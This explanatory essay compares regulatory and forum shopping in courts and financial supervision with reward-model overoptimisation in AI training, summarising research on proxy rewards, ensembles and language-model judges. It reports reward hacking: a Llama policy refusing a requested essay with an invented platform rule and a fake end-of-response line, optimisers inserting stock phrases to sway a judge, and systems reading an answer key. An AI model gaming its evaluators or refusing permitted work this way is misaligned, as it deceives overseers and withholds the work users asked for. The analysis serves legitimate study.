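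Other national regulators can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, settles the dispute with a binding decision. In December 2020 Ireland's regulator proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After the Board intervened in 2021, the final fine was €225 million. In 2023 the Irish regulator wanted to order Meta to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States but not to fine it. The Board required a fine as well, which came to €1.2 billion.

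In these cases, two evaluators judge the same facts, as in the bank rotation. But the cases include only drafts that other regulators disputed, so they exaggerate how lenient Ireland is on average. Ireland later proposed fines of €310 million for LinkedIn and €530 million for TikTok, and no other regulator objected. It may have adjusted its standards to avoid further defeats, although these companies' conduct also differed from the conduct in the earlier cases.

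The Board is less help when the lead authority is slow, because it normally has to wait for that authority's draft decision. The privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect, and the final decisions came more than four and a half years later. Another regulator can take urgent temporary measures in its own country, as Norway did against Meta's targeted advertising in 2023, but these last at most three months unless the Board steps in.

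The EU adopted a procedural reform in November 2025 to speed up such cases. It gives authorities 15 months to finish most cross-border investigations and 12 more for the most complex. The deadlines apply only from April 2027, so complainants can't rely on them yet. Even 27 months would be about half the time the Facebook and Instagram cases took, although that time included a dispute before the Board. The regulator in the country where a company has its main establishment still leads the case.

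### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | Choosing the more lenient of two enforcers | Mistakes that affect every firm, and moves to another country or type of licence |
| Rotation | Staying with the lenient supervisor | Preparing for the strict one, and reversals when the lenient one returns |
| An overruling body | Lenient decisions that others notice | Slow investigations and cases that never reach a draft |
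| Minimum standards | Treatment below the minimum | Differences above it, and in judging whether a firm meets it |

Having a single supervisor does the most to remove firms' choice of regulator. The European Central Bank has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, while national authorities supervise most of the smaller ones. But if the only supervisor overlooks a risk, there is no second examiner to find it the following year.

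Banks could find it harder to prepare for rotation if agencies drew the next examiner by lot at short notice, as courts draw judges. The lenient supervisor would still conduct half of the examinations. For Europe's banks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend fixed triggers that would let a more distant regulator step in, especially in bad times and at large banks. This addresses the finding that local supervisors become more lenient when the local economy is weak.

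Minimum standards work best for things examiners can measure. A minimum capital ratio leaves a lenient supervisor less discretion than a requirement for sound management, the component on which state and federal examiners differed most. But banks can arrange their accounts to meet a fixed numerical minimum.

*Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage* proposes letting examiners choose which banks they examine by bidding for assignments in an auction. Their pay would depend partly on whether their banks avoided failure. Banks could no longer pick a lenient examiner, and the bids would reveal what examiners knew about each bank. But an examiner whose bonus depended mainly on avoiding failures would have reason to discourage even sensible lending.

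## How AI training overoptimises a learned evaluator, and how far courts resemble one

Banks can change supervisors and plaintiffs can change courts, but an AI system in training ordinarily can't change the evaluator its developers give it, though it can exploit that evaluator's errors. Researchers have measured this exploitation more precisely than anyone has measured forum shopping, because they can rerun the training as often as they like and, in a simulation, define the right answer in advance.

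### A stand-in for true preferences

To learn when a reward model's scores stop tracking what people want, researchers would have to keep asking people, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nine tenths of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

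They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers to a question and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, changes the language model itself.

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also scored it well. Among a hundred, the proxy's top answer described a tornado as a swirling cloud of air and debris. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model is evidently an imperfect judge of riddles. The experiment measures departures from its scores, and those scores may themselves differ from what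 people want.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation had pushed the policy from the original. The divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the optimised policy and its probability under the original one, averaged over the optimised policy's answers. If the original policy would give a certain answer once in a hundred times and the new one always gives it, the divergence on that question is log 100, or about 4.6. Because the divergence behaves like a squared distance, they worked with its square root, d.

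Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed a simple curve for each method:

best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the improvement in true reward. The constant a sets the gain from optimising, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.25:

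| Distance d | Answers to choose from (n) | Improvement in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

The best result comes at d = a/2b, which is 2 here. At twice that distance, the selected answers are no better than a single answer chosen without scoring. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The last row of the table is well beyond the range they tested.

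In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and disappears when d is about 2.7 times larger. The two methods can't be compared by distance, though, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy gained less from training but didn't exploit the proxy any more than the smaller one.

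### Why noise can't explain the fall

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score cannot fully explain why the gold scores fell. If the proxy score were just the true score plus such noise, it would need the same discount as a lawyer's noisy estimate of a judge's lean. With equal variance in the noise and the true scores, for example, half of every increase in the proxy score would be real, and true quality would never fall as the proxy score rose.

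Gao and colleagues blame overoptimisation mainly on extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

The falling half of the curve is a better model of tailored claims than of forum shopping, where it has no direct counterpart. Best-of-n selection keeps one evaluator and varies the answers, whereas a plaintiff who picks the best of several judges keeps one case and varies the evaluator. Her case doesn't become any stranger as she considers more judges, but a claim does become stranger when a lawyer rewrites it to suit a judge.

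### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

Because a reward model makes its worst mistakes on unfamiliar answers, an obvious remedy is to collect new judgements on what the policy now produces and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implied for this. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model in each, and a and b stay the same, the final true reward rises by

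b·d·log k

Two rounds add 0.69bd and four add 1.39bd, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The loss from ordinary noise, which is part of a, does not change.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model. In each round, a gold model compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and those comparisons went into training the next proxy. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each time. With enough training, the first round's policies ended up worse than they started, while the later ones kept some of their improvement. Most of the benefit had come by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

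This broadly fits the prediction of diminishing gains, but it isn't a direct test, because the prediction assumes that each round continues from the last policy. The most reliable method in the simulation restarted from the original policy every round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from a policy that had already learned to exploit a proxy, a better reward model often failed to correct it. Average true reward in those runs stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

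They also compared discarding old judgements, keeping a sample, and keeping them all. Keeping them all worked best, perhaps simply because it provided more data. Gao and colleagues had found that training four times on the same comparisons did not improve true reward, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it considerably.

Conditions in the simulation are more favourable to retraining than real ones would be, because the gold model's preferences never changed and it could judge the exploitative answers correctly. Human reviewers may miss what is wrong with an answer that has been optimised to look good.

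### Groups of evaluators that share a mistake

Developers can also score each answer with several reward models and take the average. How much this helps depends on how alike their errors are. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, and a share ρ of its variance comes from a mistake common to all of them. The average over n models then has an error of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Shared part of the variance (ρ) | 3 models | 9 models | 100 models |
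|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

If half of the variance is shared, a hundred models do only slightly better than nine. Training also makes the shared part matter more than the table suggests. An output that fools only one of nine models raises its average score only slightly, so optimisation favours outputs that fool all nine.

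Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not end it, because all the members shared some errors. Groups did better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in the final stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model solving school mathematics problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

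*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows why disagreement among evaluators can fail as a warning sign. Disagreement reveals errors peculiar to one evaluator, which averaging already reduces, but not errors that all of them make. The paper also identifies a harmless kind of shared error. If every evaluator scores all answers to a particular question too highly, the same answer still wins.

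### When language models judge in training

Many developers now use a language model as the evaluator, sometimes one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Such an evaluator can consider an unfamiliar answer more flexibly than a reward model that only produces a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this flexibility makes the evaluator harder to exploit.

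They followed the same design as Gao and colleagues, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to match its scores. Some smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, which were also trained on the gold judge's reasoning, reasoned about the answer first.

Policies trained by judges that scored without reasoning all followed the familiar pattern, approaching the maximum score from the training judge while their gold scores eventually fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Gold scores kept rising for policies trained by reasoning judges, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies were earning those scores with tricks. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, a policy built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, inserted a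 line pretending that the response had ended, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. It used the same strategy in all 100 answers the researchers inspected.

The gold judge gave these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which another model, GPT-4.1, compares answers in pairs. The Llama policy beat the benchmark's baseline about 90 per cent of the time in creative writing, which placed it above several much stronger systems. Policies built on two other models did less well on the benchmark.

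Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate a proxy. The Llama policy is small by current standards, but it found by trial and error an output that worked on larger models, without needing a plan to deceive anyone.

Liu and colleagues also show that a judge's score on an ordinary accuracy test is a poor guide to how well it resists gaming. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, a judge with 14 billion parameters that did not reason scored 87.8, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Yet of the two, only the less accurate judge produced policies with high gold scores. A third judge scored 86.0 and could reason, but had not trained on the gold judge's reasoning, and policies trained against it got low gold scores. Presumably the judges that learned the gold judge's reasoning also learned its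 blind spots, so outputs that deceived them deceived the gold judge too.

### When rewriting the instructions stops helping

A court that has been misled by an argument can explain in its next opinion why the argument fails. The nearest equivalent for a language-model judge is rewriting its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of trying this on commercial systems that review contracts and computer code.

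The code judge scored 54 collections of software from 1 to 5, and at the start its scores matched the reference scores for 25 of them. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened definitions, capped the score for known defects and added verification steps, but the judge still matched only 23 to 25. When he then changed only the order of the output, so that the judge had to give its reasons before its score, it matched 28. He concludes that limiting what a judge can do works better than telling it what to value.

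The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Three more matches out of 54 could easily be luck, although the average error also fell, from 0.67 to 0.57 points. Engineers had scored only 15 of the collections, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39. The rewritten instructions may also have failed for reasons specific to them.

His examples of gaming are more convincing, because they don't depend on small differences. An optimiser that rewrote a contract reviewer's instructions found stock phrases that the judge responded to and had the reviewer put them into every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23 to 80 per cent, but the reviewer became no better at finding defects. In other tests, systems with access to stored files found the answer key and got all 47 cases right, compared with 68 per cent without access.

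Wahi discovered the cheating because one case in that set had mistakenly been written with no legitimate solution. He now includes such cases on purpose and investigates any perfect result. He also uses fixed checks that overrule the judge and reject any proposed change that breaks the required format or tells the system to read files, however highly the judge rates it.

This partly replaces an adaptive evaluator with fixed rules, which have gaps of their own. An early version of Wahi's system substituted a score of 3 whenever it couldn't read the judge's answer. The optimiser deleted the judge's entire scoring guide, which made the answers unreadable, and the resulting 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's actual scores had been. The system promoted the broken judge as an improvement until a person noticed.

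A reward made only of fixed rules can fail badly. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. The share of responses containing a usable answer fell from 90 to 11 per cent. Accuracy, counting missing answers as wrong, fell from 50 to 7 per cent. They call this strategic abstention and compare the model to a lawyer who sounds authoritative without committing to anything.

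They acknowledge that the model may simply have run out of room before it reached the answer. It had to put its answer last, responses could be no longer than 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the formula rewarded length even beyond that limit. The formula caused the failure in either case, but only a longer limit would show whether the model had learned to avoid answering. They also trained the model only once, so another run might turn out differently.

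The formula never changed during training, and a reward model does not change between retrainings, so the policy is optimised against a complicated fixed rule. This rule covers far more situations than a handwritten rule could, but the same trick will keep working however often the policy repeats it.

### Choosing which result to publish

Developers choose the reward model they train with, and often also the test whose results they announce. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, found that alignment researchers had commonly used ready-made reward models without checking them. On one test of helpfulness, three of ten such models scored the worse answer higher more than half the time. The test had errors too, because GPT-4 had helped to decide which answers were better, but a model that agrees with it only a quarter of the time is no guide to helpfulness. Carelessness explains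 the failure to check these models at least as well as a wish for a lenient evaluator does.

Companies have a clearer motive on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

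The formula for choosing the best of several judges gives a rough estimate of the advantage. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will overstate the model's quality by about 20 points on average. In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of what a company gains by choosing the highest-scoring one is real.

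Singh and colleagues propose keeping every submitted model's score public and limiting each company to testing perhaps three versions at a time. With three equally good versions, the overstatement would fall to about 8 points. A company could still test three more afterwards, so the ban on withdrawing scores matters more than the limit.

Repeat players on the leaderboard also had an advantage in data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from users' contests. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from nothing to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the inquiry because it thought its models were getting too few contests. They disclose this, and their main proposals would bind Cohere too.

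A company that withdraws 26 scores resembles the Schedule A plaintiffs who drop a case after drawing a strict judge, or an insurer that settles its weak cases and takes the strong ones to judgment. In all three examples, the public sees results that one side has selected.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract, which gives a reason to expect courts and AI training to have problems in common. A complete contract would specify what an agent earns for every action in every situation, and nobody can write one. For example, a contract to deliver peas next Tuesday may not mention hurricanes. Similarly, a designer who rewarded a boat-racing program for points did not foresee that it would circle the targets forever instead of finishing the race.

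They list parallel reasons for the gaps. People can't think of everything, and both drafting and engineering are expensive. Courts can't verify some conditions, just as engineers can't yet teach a machine some goals. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate later or to have a third party with better information, such as a judge, fill them.

A reward model resembles that third party in that it scores situations the designer never considered, but a frozen one can only extend the pattern in its training data. By contrast, a judge who decides a contract case learns what happened, hears what each side says it meant, and can draw on law and custom to supply the missing terms. Retraining brings in new information, but it seems closer to renegotiation, since the developers change the terms for the future.

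Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask whether an AI system is an opponent at all, since it has whatever goal its designer gave it, unlike a contractor, who has interests of her own. They answer that when the stated reward differs from the intended one, raising the stated reward can reduce the intended one, and they call a system in that position "weakly strategic". The Llama policy that invented a rule against essays fits this description. The comparison with litigants therefore doesn't require a machine to have motives like theirs.

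### The comparison point by point

| | Litigant before a court | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Usually one suit, sometimes a few refilings | Often hundreds of thousands or more |
| Knowledge of the evaluator | Past rulings and reputation | A score for every output |
| Reasons given | A written opinion for many important rulings | Usually none that reach the policy |
| Opposing party | Usually present, with its own lawyer | None |
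| Appeal | To a higher court, at the loser's expense | Only if developers check the results another way |
| Punishment for trying | Costs, dismissal, occasionally a fine | A lower score |
| Who picks the evaluator | Often the plaintiff | The developers |

A model gains more from learning across many attempts than from the chance that one of them gets lucky. If all attempts were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of a million would be only about three times as far above average as the best of twelve. But in training, each scored answer shifts later ones towards whatever worked. In the experiments with reasoning judges, gold scores began to climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, each using at least 1,024 answers. A lawyer who could file that many complaints before the same judge, adjusting each based on the last, would find weaknesses that no ordinary lawyer will.

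The policy also gets more useful feedback than a litigant does. A court often gives a litigant only a win or a loss, months after filing. Liu and colleagues gave their policies fractional scores, calculated from how likely the AI judge was to give each mark, so that small improvements would show. Such detailed feedback makes training efficient, but it also makes the AI judge's weaknesses easier to find.

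A judge's written reasons can help an appeals court correct a mistake, but they can also help a tax planner design the next scheme. In the usual training loop, the policy receives only the judge model's score, so the model's reasons give it no direct help, while developers can read them. Wahi's code judge praised a program for "defensive" error handling that discarded every error, and anyone who read this would have known that the judge had misunderstood. But reasons are useful only if they reveal what drove the decision. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned in their reasons the sympathy that seems to have influenced them.

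For tailored claims, the most important difference between AI training and a court is probably that training usually has no opponent with a reason to point out that an answer is a trick. Comparing answers in pairs doesn't supply one, because the other answer can't reply. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy on such comparisons, its answers claimed that the user had imposed extra requirements that only those answers met. GPT-4.1 tended to accept the claim and mark down the other answer, whereas an opposing lawyer would have read out the original request.

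A second evaluator can serve as an appeal. The gold model could have done this for the judges that scored without reasoning, because it detected the fall in quality that they missed. But it would have upheld nearly every bad decision by the reasoning judges. An appeal court that shares a trial judge's outlook has the same limitation, though litigants can't test thousands of arguments on it first.

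Training barely punishes a failed trick beyond giving that answer a low score, whereas a litigant who is caught can lose her claim or pay a fine. Developers could subtract points whenever they detect a trick. In the formula for refiling, where the cost of an attempt is a + pF, a is close to zero for a policy, so deterrence would depend on the chance of detection p and the penalty F. If the penalty fell only on tricks the detector recognises, the tricks it misses would be the most rewarding ones, and training would move the policy towards them.

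The reforms in Waco and the rules for assigning judges at random are of little use in AI training because of the difference in the last row. They are relevant mainly where companies decide which evaluator counts, as on the leaderboard.

### Do the remedies carry over?

Retraining a reward model resembles setting precedent, because both use past exploits to decide future cases. The finding that it is best to keep every old judgement also fits courts, which seldom discard precedents. But a precedent sets a rule that lower courts must follow at once, while retraining adjusts millions of numbers and may not generalise from the examples. Courts can also apply a new reading of the law to the person whose case prompted it, as when Evelyn Gregory had to pay tax on the scheme that changed the law. A policy keeps the behaviour it learned from the old reward model unless its developers undo it.

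Developers can discard a model that has learned to exploit its evaluator and start again from a copy that never did, the approach that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. Courts have no equivalent option, because lawyers remember which tactics have succeeded.

A group of reward models resembles a panel of appeal judges. Both reduce the influence of one member's peculiarities, but both fail when the members share a bias. A panel drawn from a court where one party's presidents appointed nearly all the judges is like a group of reward models with the same pretraining. Judges, however, also hear argument from both sides, try to persuade one another, and can publish a dissent that shows later courts the weak point in a ruling. Averaging reward models' scores produces a single number, so if only one model detects a problem, its low score is hidden.

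Developers can use the lowest score in the group instead of the average, which is like requiring a unanimous panel. In the retraining experiments, this worked better with larger reward models than with smaller ones. An output that every model in the group overrates will still score too high.

The usual restraint on a policy is a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's score as it moves away from where it started. It resembles a charge for refiling a lawsuit, since both discourage further searching for a better result. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping the training early, and that at any given distance from the start, the policy was no better than it would have been without a penalty. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty did not prevent the gaming of their judges.

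A little arithmetic shows how hard it is to set. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so write it as p·d, and let the penalty be λd². The policy then gains from moving further until

d = p/2λ

In the curve for reinforcement learning, the whole gain in true quality disappears at about 2.7 times the best distance. A developer who sets λ at 37 per cent of its ideal value therefore gets no improvement from the training. To find the ideal value, she would need to know where true quality peaks, which she can't learn from the reward model.

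A refiling charge also applies to every attempt, even one that changes only the judge, whereas a KL penalty depends on how far a policy moves from its starting point, however many attempts it makes. A policy can therefore try a vast number of answers close to that point with little penalty. As Gao and colleagues note, a very small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially. Instead of relying on charges, a court can send a refiled suit back to the first judge, which removes the benefit of refiling. This remedy doesn't help in training, where the policy has the same judge throughout. It would suit a leaderboard better, if a company that withdrew a model and submitted a near-copy under another name had to keep the first score.
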